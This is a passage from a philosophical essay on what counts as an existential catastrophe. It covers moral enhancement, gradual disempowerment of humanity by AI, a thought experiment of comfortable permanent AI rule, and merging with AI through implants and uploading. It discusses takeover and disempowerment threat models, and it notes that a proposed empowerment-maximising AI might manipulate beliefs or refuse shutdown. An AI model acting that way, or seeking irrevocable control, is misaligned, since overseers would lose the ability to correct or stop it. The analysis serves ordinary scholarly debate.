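Leaving human nature alone might be dangerous too. Rueda notes that enhancement could help prevent extinction, and cites *Unfit for the Future* (2012) by Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu. They argue that human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools, so people care most about those close to them and about the near future. That was less of a problem when one person could kill only a few others. Technology may soon let a small group cause what they call Ultimate Harm, which would make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. They doubt that moral education alone will improve people quickly enough, and want research into biomedical ways of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice.

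The philosopher John Harris objects that people who are unable to do wrong have lost a valuable freedom. Persson and Savulescu reply that someone too decent to consider murder is no less free than someone who has to resist the temptation. This is a good reply if the enhancement makes people care more about others, but not if it only makes certain acts impossible.

The number of people who would have to be enhanced is a more practical difficulty. Suppose a million people can build a weapon that could end civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it each year. The chance of disaster is then about 63% a year. If 90% of them receive a perfectly effective enhancement, the chance falls to about 10% a year, which still makes disaster within a century almost certain. To reduce the risk to about 10% a century, the programme would have to reach 99.9% of them. Volunteers would not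 be enough, since people who want to destroy the world are unlikely to come forward. Persson and Savulescu suggested in 2008, for much the same reason, that safe moral enhancement should be compulsory.

A drug could do this without changing the species, but every generation would have to take it, so a government might prefer a heritable change. Some people already hope that heritable enhancement will protect humanity. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-founder of the Berkeley Genomics Project, told Undark that AI is "pretty likely to completely destroy the world" and that a more intelligent generation might be better able to prevent this. Children conceived in 2027 will not be adults until the mid-2040s, so the plan can work only if dangerous AI does not arrive before then.

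A programme of heritable enhancement could reduce existential risk on one account and be an existential catastrophe on another. Suppose a compulsory programme would reduce the risk of extinction from 20% to 5% but would eventually turn everyone into a new species. If a person values the human and enhanced futures at 100 each, and extinction at 0, the programme raises expected value from 80 to 95. For a bioconservative who values the enhanced future at 0, it lowers expected value from 80 to 0, which is as bad as certain extinction. Torres would count the change to a new species as a form of extinction.

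Many bioconservatives would give the enhanced future some value. With a threshold of one half in Greaves's test, the programme is an existential catastrophe if they value that future below about 42, and an improvement if they value it above about 84. Between those figures, the programme makes things worse, but not by enough to count as an existential catastrophe. Even someone who hated the idea of moral enhancement might well value the resulting future above 84 if it left people recognisably human.

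### Verdicts on four changes

| Change | Bioconservative | Transhumanist | Pluralist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild enhancement | Not a catastrophe in itself, but it may lead to one | A small gain | Not a catastrophe if parents can refuse |
| A split into two species | The human form survives, but equal rights and peace are in danger | Acceptable if peaceful | Possibly the best outcome, if both kinds are free and secure |
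| Complete replacement by enhanced descendants | A catastrophe | A success if their lives are conscious and better | A catastrophe if someone imposes it for good; otherwise pluralists disagree |
| A permanent ban on enhancement | A success, unless it leaves humanity unable to prevent extinction | A catastrophe if much better lives were likely enough | A catastrophe for political pluralists, but not for those who only require Nussbaum's capabilities |

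Whether allowing mild enhancement counts as an existential catastrophe depends heavily on what people expect it to lead to. For the bioconservative who values an unmodified future at 100 and complete replacement at 0, allowing it would remove only a ninth of the future's expected value if it raised the chance of replacement from 10% to 20%. If it raised the chance above 55%, it would remove more than half, and the decision to allow it would itself be an existential catastrophe.

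Such a person could approve of each mild enhancement on its own and still want a firm limit, such as the present human maximum that Agar proposes. The exact limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but it could still be reasonable, as speed limits are.

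## Gradual disempowerment by AI

People could keep the bodies and minds they have now and still lose control of their future. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen without any AI rebelling or seizing power. Companies, governments and ordinary people would gradually hand over work to AI systems that did it better, until nobody could take it back.

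### Why institutions have served people

The argument starts from an explanation of why modern institutions treat people as well as they do. People influence them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Economies, states and cultures have also never been able to run without people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this less visible influence may matter more.

In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and because the customer has earned wages too. If AI did nearly all this work more cheaply, most people would lose the income that gives others a reason to serve them. More and more economic activity might then consist of AI systems supplying other AI systems.

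States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given rulers a reason to educate people and grant them rights. Even a dictator needs police who will obey. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. If machines also did the policing, there would be no officers to refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

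In culture, the harm an idea can do has been limited, because a belief that ruined everyone who held it would run out of believers. AI systems could keep such a belief in circulation even if no person held it. A small early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, and their writing entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in other companies' models.

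Kulveit and colleagues argue that even a healthy state would only shift the burden if it tried to rescue a failing economy by, for example, taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. People who used to fund the state would now depend on it financially, so they would have less leverage over it just when they needed it most. Meanwhile, companies could spend their profits from automation on lobbying and advertising for more of it.

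*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people's everyday use of AI models can disempower them, suggests that before people have to compete with autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are efficient, but their work reflects the assistant's values more than the humans', important work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it.

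### Owners, rebels and rival governments

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, objects that humans would still own the capital even if they earned no wages. If AIs were not paid, all income would go to human owners, and if they were, governments could tax their income. A few people would probably become extremely powerful, rather than everyone losing power. The notes rate a future in which engineers solve the technical problem of aligning AI but all humans still lose power as about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

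Ownership isn't always enough to keep power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats had no tireless, brilliant advisers working only for them. The objection is good if owners can get AI that reliably tells them the truth and does what they ask, and much weaker otherwise.

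Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual disempowerment scenarios for including only feedback that makes things worse, as if society would not resist its own decline. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently, so Jedlička expects their paths to diverge further.

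The machine-breakers failed to stop the machines even though they could still withhold their labour. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, resistance gets weaker as AI replaces workers and police, so these precedents are a better guide to early automation than to late automation. Jedlička's point about governments is harder to answer, because global, permanent disempowerment requires the same outcome in every region. Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries that gave up the economic benefits of AI could fall behind those that didn't. But a country can fall far behind and still govern itself if its stronger neighbours leave it alone.

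### Loss of influence, or what follows from it

Jedlička's criticism is about how likely the outcome is. It leaves open whether the outcome would be an existential catastrophe, and Kulveit and colleagues give two different reasons for thinking it would be.

The more straightforward reason to count gradual disempowerment as an existential catastrophe is that people might die. Human beings need a lot of land, energy and materials to live well, and AI systems could outbid them for all three. "Gradual Disempowerment" calls the extreme case absolute disempowerment, in which "even basic self-preservation and sustenance may become unfeasible". Its executive summary adds that the process could plausibly lead to extinction. People with very different views of human nature could agree that this would be a catastrophe.

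The other reason is the loss of influence itself. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich while more and more of the economy serves goals that mean nothing to them. Kulveit and colleagues say this would be an "enormous loss of human potential" even if the quality of life never fell below its current level, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it had chosen. But they say the cultural equivalent is not obviously bad in itself. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence in the states that now surround them.

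The second reason is hard to defend by the paper's standard, which counts a system as aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want. If an AI-made culture taught everyone to want good food, pleasant company and no part in politics, an economy that satisfied those wants would count as perfectly aligned. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that culture shapes what people want, and that many past societies would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. Condemning a world whose inhabitants are content to have no say in it requires a view of what is good for people beyond what they want.

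Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) includes as a separate premise that the permanent and unintentional disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who expects AI systems to create a good future could accept the rest of the argument and reject this premise. The word "unintentional" excludes cases where people give up power on purpose.

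In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe humanity as permanently disempowered if it loses both meaningful influence over the long-term direction of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. Delegation, however extensive, doesn't meet this standard if people could still change the arrangement. Two centuries without influence wouldn't meet it either, unless something would continue to prevent recovery. They add that even permanent disempowerment is existential only if it curtails humanity's future potential, and that deciding this involves value judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count.

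### Comfortable dependence

A test case can separate the loss of influence from the harm it might cause. Suppose ten billion people live to 150 in good health, with friends, families, gardens and orchestras. AI systems run the economy and the government, and control which ideas spread beyond small groups. They keep everyone safe and leave people's private lives alone. No human has, or ever will have, any influence over these arrangements.

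Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. These people have suffered complete disenfranchisement, because humans no longer influence the shape of civilisation, but not incapacitation, which is the loss of the power to build a good life. It is less clear whether they suffer domination, which means being under someone's illegitimate power. The AIs never interfere in private life but could do so whenever they liked, and some philosophers think that is enough for domination. Bales leaves open whether disempowerment might sometimes be desirable.

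The case has three versions. In the first, the AIs feel nothing. In the second, they are conscious and flourish. In the third, people freely choose to have fewer children, so each generation is a quarter smaller than the one before. The table shows whether the result counts as a catastrophe under each account.

| Account | The AIs feel nothing | The AIs flourish | Human numbers dwindle |
|---|---|---|---|
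| Bioconservative who follows Habermas | Yes, because people are no longer authors of the rules they live by | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, and the human form disappears too |
| Bioconservative who follows Sandel | Not obviously | Not obviously | Not because of any drive for mastery |
| Transhumanist who values any flourishing mind | Yes, if the AIs take most of the resources | No, a success | Only if the AIs feel nothing |
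| Transhumanist who wants humans to develop | Yes, if people cannot enhance themselves | Yes, if people cannot enhance themselves | Yes, because nobody is left to develop |
| Pluralist who uses Nussbaum's list | Yes, because people have no political control | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, but not because of the falling numbers |
| Political pluralist | Yes, because no community can govern itself | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, for the same reason |

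Habermas objected to designing children because he thought people need to see themselves as authors of their own lives. He applied the same idea to politics, arguing that citizens are free only if they can see themselves as authors of the laws that bind them. The ten billion people cannot see themselves this way, so by his account they are not free. Jonas would probably agree that something essential had been lost, since people who cannot affect the future can hardly take responsibility for it.

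Sandel objected to the drive for mastery, and these people have given mastery up. They did not build the machines they were born among, though the machines could be seen as the final result of that drive. Sandel has defended self-government in other work and would probably dislike the comfortable case for that reason, but his argument against enhancement doesn't include that reason. A bioconservative who cared only about the human form might even be pleased, because the AIs could protect it more reliably than any treaty.

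For a transhumanist who values any flourishing mind, whether gradual disempowerment is a catastrophe depends mainly on what the AIs are like. Bostrom calls a rich civilisation without consciousness a "Disneyland with no children". In this scenario ten billion humans would still enjoy some of the wealth, but if unconscious AIs spread through the galaxy, nearly everything they built would benefit nobody. If the AIs are conscious and live well, those who accept the argument for replacing humanity would consider the outcome a success and the happiness of the remaining humans an additional good.

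Other transhumanists would ask whether people in this example are free to enhance themselves as part of their private lives. If so, some might eventually become intelligent enough to regain influence, which the example rules out. The AIs could prevent this by always staying ahead. Otherwise they would have to limit human abilities, and humanity would then lose the chance to become posthuman as well as its influence.

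The ten billion may own property, but they can never take part in political decisions, so they fall permanently below Nussbaum's threshold for control over one's environment. They might still pass the narrower test of practical reason and affiliation alone, since they plan their own lives and love one another. A pluralist who uses that test would have to explain what is so terrible about their situation or accept that it isn't an existential catastrophe.

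Political pluralists object more specifically that the AIs may allow thousands of ways of living, but none in which a people governs itself by its own laws. For some communities, including many Indigenous nations, self-government is part of the way of life and not just a means of protecting it.

In the dwindling version, only one person would be left after about 80 generations. About 40 billion people would live in total, including the first ten billion, and a steady population would reach that number in four generations. Someone who objects only to the process of dying out would find little wrong with this decline, but someone who also counts the loss of future people would consider that loss by far the worst part. People who wanted to reverse the decline could have more children themselves, but they would lack the influence to change the housing, schools or culture that discouraged everyone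 else.

Greaves's expected-value test is less severe on comfortable dependence than most of the verdicts in the table. Suppose a secure, self-governing human future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. Suppose also that humanity had a 20% chance of dying out early, which made its prospects worth 80, and that AI rule removes this risk. If an existential catastrophe must destroy more than half of that expected value, AI rule qualifies only if the resulting future is worth less than 40. Self-government would then have to account for more than 60% of the value of a human future. Few people would value it that much more than love, friendship and music. They could still reach 60% by counting everything a self-governing humanity might have gone on to achieve, but then the catastrophe would lie mostly in those lost achievements.

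### Control as protection

The test case stipulates that everyone is safe, which removes the most common reason for wanting control. People who still find the outcome terrible either value control for its own sake or don't quite believe the stipulation. Their doubt would be reasonable, since Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions neglect people they don't need, and nobody in the test case would have any leverage if the AIs began to change.

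Suppose there is a 1% chance each century that the AIs will turn on humanity or fatally neglect it. Humanity would then last about 10,000 years on average, a tiny fraction of the billion years the Earth may remain habitable. But a self-governing humanity might have a 2% chance each century of destroying itself, in which case it would last only about 5,000 years on average. Anyone who values control purely as protection should then prefer to be ruled by the AIs.

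*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly concludes that refusing to hand control to properly aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and better decision-makers might give people more of what they want. This is a strong argument for delegating a great deal, but a much weaker one for doing so irrevocably, because people who could take power back would get most of the same benefits and could still act if the AIs got worse. The exception is when people's ability to take back power is itself the main danger, perhaps because they would use it to start a war.

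Even if everyone alive voted to hand power to AIs permanently, the decision would also bind their grandchildren, who never agreed to it. Carlsmith's premise would not apply, because the disempowerment would be intentional, but a political pluralist would object to it as strongly as to unintentional disempowerment.

### Control for its own sake

The republican tradition in political philosophy, which Philip Pettit revived, offers a reason to value control even when nothing goes wrong. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel at any time and the slave could not stop him. The ten billion are in the same position, however well the AIs treat them. If this is right, comfortable dependence is always bad for people, even if the AIs never change.

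The argument seems to imply that believers in an all-powerful God should regard themselves as slaves, because they think they live under a power that could interfere with them at any time. Most don't, and they can reply that God's authority is legitimate. An admirer of the AIs might say the same about the AIs' authority, so the argument also needs an account of what makes power legitimate. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the players train and where they play. The coach has power over the team without dominating it, because the players consent and the coach acts for their benefit. The ten billion also benefit, but nobody can ask for their consent in a way that would make any difference.

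*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that autonomy is in many ways essential to being human. It describes autonomous people as able to act on second-order desires, or desires about who they want to be, while other animals act only on impulse. This supports Habermas's concern, but it doesn't clearly show that the comfortable case is bad, because someone with no influence over the state can still decide to become more patient or learn the cello. The argument is more persuasive against AIs that shape culture so thoroughly that people's ideas of who they want to be also come from them.

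If human power is valuable for its own sake, one response is to build AI that aims to increase it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a system that tries to raise a combined measure of individual humans' power, instead of their welfare. Such a system might sometimes manipulate people's beliefs or refuse to let them switch it off, if this raised the combined measure. The proposal leaves open whether that would be undesirable, but it surely would be for anyone who values collective control, because people could each have many options and still be unable to decide whether the system should keep running.

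*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the philosopher Sven Nyholm's view that self-control is usually good but control over other people is not, slavery being the clearest example. In the version of the test case where the AIs are conscious, humans who regained complete command would be doing to the AIs what Pettit's followers object to the AIs doing to humans. A shared government would avoid this, but with ten billion humans and perhaps trillions of AIs, equal votes would leave humans with almost no influence.

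### Whether most people ever had any control

For most of history, most people had no vote, little property and no say in whether their country went to war. A medieval peasant might gladly have traded places with one of the ten billion. Chin and colleagues also mention the view that humanity cannot lose control of AI because it never had control.

Their own definition allows a partial answer. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not foregone conclusions, and to achieve them reliably. Control comes in levels, and a shepherd who lets a dog do the herding still controls the flock. Humanity has no headquarters and no explicit plan, so they describe its control as a "collective capacity to set and reset goals that determine what future it inhabits". One of their examples is the recovery of the ozone layer, after people noticed that certain chemicals were destroying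 it, agreed to ban them and enforced the ban. In comfortable dependence, individuals would keep control of their private lives, but humanity could never again set and achieve a collective goal like this.

On this account, a group can lose control even if none of its members ever had much. A citizen of a world democracy has one vote among ten billion, so they would lose almost no personal influence if they woke up in the comfortable case, but the group would lose its influence. Even without voting, peasants contributed to the group's influence because lords needed their labour and feared their revolts, and over several centuries their descendants gained rights. The ten billion people in the comfortable case have no such leverage and no prospect of gaining it, so their position is worse than the peasants' in one respect, however much better they live.

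This still leaves open whether "the group" should mean the human species or all the people in it. Suppose a human dictator ruled the comfortable world instead of the AIs, treated everyone equally well and named a human successor. By Bales's definition, humanity would not be fully disenfranchised, because a human would still decide where civilisation was going. But for everyone else, life would be almost the same as under the AIs. Someone who thinks AI rule would be a catastrophe but the dictator's rule would not must care that the ruler is human, much as Williams thought people could reasonably take humanity's side against wise aliens. Both kinds of rule fail Nussbaum's test, and political pluralists would also condemn both, because people do not govern themselves under either.

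## Merging with AI and uploading

Some people think humans could avoid losing control to AI by merging with it. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) quotes Elon Musk's suggestion that people could avoid becoming outmoded through "some sort of merger of biological intelligence and machine intelligence". Whether this would save humanity depends on what he means by "merger", a word people use for at least four different things.

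### Four things called merging

The mildest kind of merging is relying on AI as an outside tool, such as a phone that remembers appointments and drafts letters. An implant links the brain to a computer but leaves the brain in place. In step-by-step replacement, surgeons or tiny robots swap brain tissue for artificial parts until no tissue is left. Uploading copies a whole brain at once. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes one method: freezing the brain, slicing it thinly, recording the neurons and connections in each layer, and loading the result into a computer simulation. The process destroys the original brain. Chalmers wrote that no scanner that could do this harmlessly was on the horizon.

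Chalmers counts step-by-step replacement as a form of uploading too, since all the processing may end up on a computer. It is still worth distinguishing from uploading by slicing the brain, because many people who would refuse the slicing might accept a series of small replacements.

How deeply a device is implanted in the head is a poor measure of how far someone has merged with it. Someone who asks a chatbot about every decision may have merged with AI more thoroughly than someone whose implant only moves a cursor. Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory, and argued that the notebook is part of his mind. Turner and Schneider suggest that such aids could strengthen a person's continuity over time by preserving memories that would otherwise be lost. They are less sure about lifelogs, which record a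 person's experiences and edit them into a story, because the wearer may not be the author of that story.

### Brain implants in 2026

Most implants do little more than move a cursor, though some can also turn attempted speech into text. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man paralysed by ALS, a disease that attacks the nerve cells controlling movement. He has 256 electrodes in the part of the brain that controls speech. When he tries to talk, software estimates which sounds he is attempting and a language model finds the most likely words. Over nearly two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present. He communicated almost two million words, at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job.

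Musk's company Neuralink has worked with more than 30 participants. In November 2026 it announced that US regulators had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the late stage of testing that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still experimental. China has already approved a brain implant. Liu (2026) reports in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* that surgeons in Shanghai performed the first commercial implantation in July, on a man whose hands had been impaired since a car accident. The device reads signals from just outside the brain's outer membrane and uses them to drive equipment that helps him move his hand.

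Some companies have larger ambitions. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the startup's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the startup in a personal capacity, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) cites a report that it raised $252 million in its first round. Vance, in *The Merge*, calls Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, "the closest thing we have to a cyborg". But Arbaugh's implant and the other two devices carry their users' intentions to a computer and don't make anyone think faster or better.

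### Whether the person survives

People have little reason to doubt that they will still be themselves after getting an implant that only reads brain signals. Whether they would survive having their brain replaced or copied depends on what makes someone the same person over time. On the psychological view, a person survives if their memories, beliefs and character continue in the right way. On the biological view, they survive only if their living brain or body does, so uploading kills them and creates a replica.

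In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, cited by Chalmers, 34% favoured a psychological view of personal identity and 17% a biological one. The survey also asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. On this question, 38% favoured the view that the person survives and 31% the view that the person dies. Walker's *Personal Identity and Uploading* (2011) argues that uploading raises no harder questions about identity than bodily transfers like this one. If so, someone who would step into the teletransporter should not object to uploading unless they doubt that a computer could have a mind.

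Both views have awkward consequences. The biological view implies that a patient would survive even if a surgeon erased everything in their brain and installed a stranger's memories and character. The psychological view has trouble with duplicates. Chalmers imagines a scanner that uploads a man called Dave without harming him, leaving BioDave, who has the original brain, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer. Both remember Dave's life. They can't both be Dave, because then they would be the same person, and they are already having different thoughts. BioDave seems to have the better claim. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain could turn DigiDave into Dave.

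Derek Parfit argued that people should care about psychological continuity rather than identity. He imagined a person's two brain hemispheres going into two new bodies, both of which wake up with that person's memories. The original person can't be identical to both. Yet if only one hemisphere had survived the operation, most people would say that the patient had lived, and the survival of both can hardly be as bad as death. Someone can be psychologically continuous with two later people at once, so on Parfit's view DigiDave gives Dave what matters in survival, whether or not they are the same person.

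This is hard to believe from BioDave's position. Suppose he learns, a week after the scan, that he will die the next day. DigiDave shares all but the last week of his memories, so on Parfit's view BioDave's situation is about as good as ordinary survival. BioDave would probably still be terrified. Parfit thought such fears rest on a mistake about what a person is. But BioDave wants to know whether he will have any more experiences, and learning that DigiDave will have many does not seem to answer that question.

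### Replacing a brain one per cent at a time

Chalmers is unsure about scanning and says he would hesitate before having it done, but he is fairly confident that people could survive gradual replacement. In his example, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon that works exactly as the tissue did. Losing 1% surely doesn't kill Dave, so he is still Dave after the first month. The same reasoning applies to each later month, so he is still Dave at month 100, when his brain is entirely artificial. Anyone who disagrees seems to have to say that Dave died in a particular month or, if the steps are smaller, when a particular neuron was replaced. They could instead say that he died gradually, but then the ordinary turnover of matter in the brain might be gradually killing everyone.

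The obvious objection is that small steps can add up to a large change, as they did over the fifty generations of enhanced children. Chalmers can reply that this doesn't show Dave dies, because Dave's stream of consciousness might run unbroken from the first month to the last. That would be about as good a reason to think he survives as anyone has to think they will survive until tomorrow.

The next step in Chalmers's argument raises a more troublesome objection. If Dave can survive replacement over years, he can presumably survive it over hours, then seconds, and finally all at once. Chalmers offers this as a reason for optimism about instant uploading, but someone who is certain that instant uploading is death can use the same link to conclude that gradual replacement is death too. Defenders of gradual replacement can reply that the intermediate stages matter, because each new part joins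 a working brain, as a new plank joins an existing ship. But then they can no longer use Chalmers's argument to show that instant uploading is safe.

The philosopher Susan Schneider is more worried. She and Turner imagine a clinic in 2045 selling a package called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. If a person is essentially their brain, the procedure would kill the customers. Nautilus' *You Won't Survive a Merger with AI* reports her warning that people who enhance themselves may end their lives without knowing it.

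Supporters of merging often reply that the mind is like software, which can move from one machine to another. Turner and Schneider object that a program is abstract, like an equation, and has no location, whereas minds exist in time and make things happen. Supporters can easily revise their claim to say that a mind is a running program, which has a location and effects, and which people routinely move between computers. This revision doesn't solve the problem of duplicates, though, since two computers can run the same program.

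Schneider's case is stronger when it rests on the fact that nobody knows which theory of personal identity is true. She thinks this is harder to test than whether a machine is conscious, because an upload would sincerely believe itself to be the original whether or not it was. She and Turner therefore want regulators to make sellers of brain enhancements explain the dispute to customers, much as clinics offer counselling before genetic tests. They also provisionally recommend biological enhancements over ones that replace brain tissue. This advice is sensible for anyone with a healthy brain, but less helpful for someone with a month to live, who may prefer a doubtful chance of survival to none.

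### Agar's wager

Nicholas Agar thinks people can decide against uploading without settling these questions. *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (Agar 2011) argues that uploading is irrational as long as it carries some risk of failure that nobody can eliminate. Agar presents the choice as a wager on whether John Searle is right that computers only manipulate symbols and cannot think. Uploading is death if Searle is right, and if he is wrong it brings only a small gain, because anyone able to upload will also be able to stay biological and enjoy excellent medicine. A commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies adds that Agar is arguing against scanning and copying, not gradual replacement. The availability of artificial brain parts is one of his reasons for thinking people could do without uploading.

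Agar modelled the argument on Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance that God exists is supposed to make belief rational. Neil Levy replies in *Searle's Wager* that "avoid whatever might kill you" is not a usable rule, because too many actions carry some risk of death. Pascal could ignore how small the probability was because he thought the reward was infinite, but the gains and losses from uploading are finite. Agar later conceded that the probabilities matter.

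How much risk of death is worth taking to upload depends on how long the person would live with and without it. Someone who would live another 200 years in a biological body or 1,000 as an upload, and who wants as many years as possible on average, should upload unless the chance that it kills them is above 80%. If the upload would last only 220 years, the limit falls to about 9%. For someone who will otherwise die next week, almost any chance of success is enough. Agar's wager against uploading is therefore sound for healthy people who have little to gain, which is the situation he expects healthy people to be in, but not for the dying.

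### When everyone merges

These arguments are about what one person should do. The New Atlantis cites a 1999 prediction by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that the human race would choose to "merge with technology", leaving almost none of our kind by 2100.

Suppose people merge with AI gradually and voluntarily. Everyone starts with an AI assistant, gets an implant at 20, and begins replacing their brain and body at 40, one per cent a month. At every stage they can talk to friends who are further along and who say they feel exactly like themselves. People stop having biological children and design artificial ones instead. Eventually, no living human tissue remains.

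If everyone uploads by gradual replacement, and Chalmers is right about that process, nobody dies. But Homo sapiens then has no members left, so on the species answer humanity has ended. Finneron-Burns, who does not count uploads as human, would presumably agree that it has.

Unlike the brilliant descendants of enhanced parents, these people remember being human, so they can compare the two conditions. A bioconservative who says these people have lost something precious has to explain why they don't miss it. The process might have changed what they care about, but someone would have to show that it did.

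In the opposite case, everyone agrees to have their brain destructively scanned on the same night, and an upload of each person wakes up the next morning. If the uploads are conscious but the biological view of identity is true, eight billion people have died. Their replicas open the schools, go back to half-finished novels and look after the children's replicas, and they hold no funerals because they believe that everyone survived.

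On the capacities answer, humanity has continued. Humanity normally outlives its members, since everyone who was alive in 1850 is now dead, but it is odd for them all to die at once without anybody noticing. If each of them lost 40 years, the total loss is 320 billion years of life. That is less than a millionth of the years in the 10^16 future lives that Bostrom thinks the Earth could support, so it would hardly count under Greaves's test if the replicas' lives were as good as human ones. Although the night would be the greatest loss of life in history, it would not be an existential catastrophe by that test.

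Finneron-Burns points out that the good of humanity and the good of individuals can conflict. Protecting humanity from climate change, for example, might require people to give up a great deal. Merging can create a conflict in either direction, since the species ends in the gentle case even though every person survives, and in the overnight case only the civilisation survives, without its people. A person deciding whether to merge and a government deciding whether to allow it therefore face different questions, and a reassuring answer to one may not help with the other.

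### Merged minds that feel nothing

Both cases assume that the merged beings are conscious. If artificial parts can't support experience, the result is a civilization that stays active but has no conscious members, as in Bostrom's scenario of evolution without consciousness. Nearly all bioconservatives, transhumanists and pluralists would call this a catastrophe. The exceptions would be people who value intelligence or knowledge even when no one enjoys it, and those who think human extinction would be no loss.

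Chalmers thinks Dave is unlikely to lose consciousness as his neurons are replaced. If each artificial part does exactly what the old neurons did, Dave will continue to behave normally. His consciousness would therefore have to vanish with the loss of one particular neuron, or fade while he insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible. People can be wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton's syndrome, for example, are blind but insist that they can see. But they also walk into furniture, whereas Dave would do everything normally, so their case gives only limited support to the idea that his consciousness could fade without his noticing.

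Chalmers admits that no "consciousness meter" exists to settle the matter. He expects people to be convinced once they have friends with partly artificial brains. They probably would be, but those friends would behave the same way with or without consciousness, so people's conviction would not be good evidence that the friends were conscious.

Schneider has proposed a chip test, in which doctors would use a chip to replace tissue in a part of the brain that supports consciousness, then ask whether the patient had lost any experience. If the patient said that colours had disappeared, for example, that would be strong evidence that the chip was not a good enough substitute. A report that everything was fine would be much weaker evidence that the chip had worked, because a chip that sent exactly the right signals to the rest of the brain would produce that report even if it contributed nothing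 to experience.

The risk is also much worse for humanity than it looks to any one person. If an ordinary operation kills one patient in ten and everybody has it, 800 million people die and more than seven billion survive. But if there is a 10% chance that a certain kind of chip cannot support consciousness, there is a 10% chance that everyone who relies on it is gone. An old or sick person might reasonably take that gamble, but it would be reckless for everyone to take it. This is a good reason to keep some people unmerged, at least until the evidence improves.

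Greaves's preferred definition gives a strange result for such a gamble. Suppose that people put the chance of failure at 5%, that success would be as good as staying human, and that everyone merges. Expected value falls by only 5%, which is too little to count as an existential catastrophe. If the chips do fail, nobody is left to discover it and revise the estimate, so the expected loss may never become large enough to count. Greaves keeps as an alternative a definition based on actual outcomes, which would classify the failed merger as an existential catastrophe however reasonable it had seemed.

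### Merging as protection

Even if merged minds are conscious, merging would probably not keep humans from being overtaken. Chalmers writes that to match the speed and capacity of machines, people will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely". Amdahl's law, which limits how much a task speeds up when only part of it is accelerated, supports him. If a merged person's brain does half the steps in a task and the machine does the other half instantly, the person finishes only twice as fast. For the person to work 1,000 times faster, the brain can do at most one step in a thousand. As AI gets faster, a merged person can keep up only by leaving more of the thinking to the machine.

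Implants therefore offer little protection of this kind, because they leave the slow part in place. Step-by-step replacement and uploading offer more, since they could speed up the person's own thinking, but people might not survive either process.

The man in the trial by Card and colleagues stays in control of his words because he knows what he meant to say and can compare it with what appears on the screen. He can correct each sentence the software decodes before he rates it. In the sentences he corrected, about one word in eight changed. He can also turn on a privacy mode that stops the system from recording. If an implant supplied ideas as well as words, users would have less to compare them with, and might not be able to tell the machine's suggestions from their own thoughts.

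Turner and Schneider also worry that a government or an employer could make implants compulsory, or that a company could read its customers' thoughts or cut off their access. In Edge's *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider says that AI companies should not decide what shape the mind takes. People who lost control in this way would suffer much the same loss of influence as people who never merged, but the system would also have direct access to their brains.

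Merging has a more basic problem as a defence against dangerous AI. Connecting AI to people's brains makes them more vulnerable unless they know how to build AI they can trust, and if they know that, trustworthy AI could protect them from outside their heads, so they have less need to merge. The main exception is an accurate upload, which could think faster than a human without any separate AI and would begin with human values. But whoever owned the computer could pause the upload, edit it or make a thousand copies of it, which is more power than any ruler has had over a biological subject.

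### Verdicts on four kinds of merging

| Kind of merging | Bioconservative | Transhumanist | Pluralist |
|---|---|---|---|
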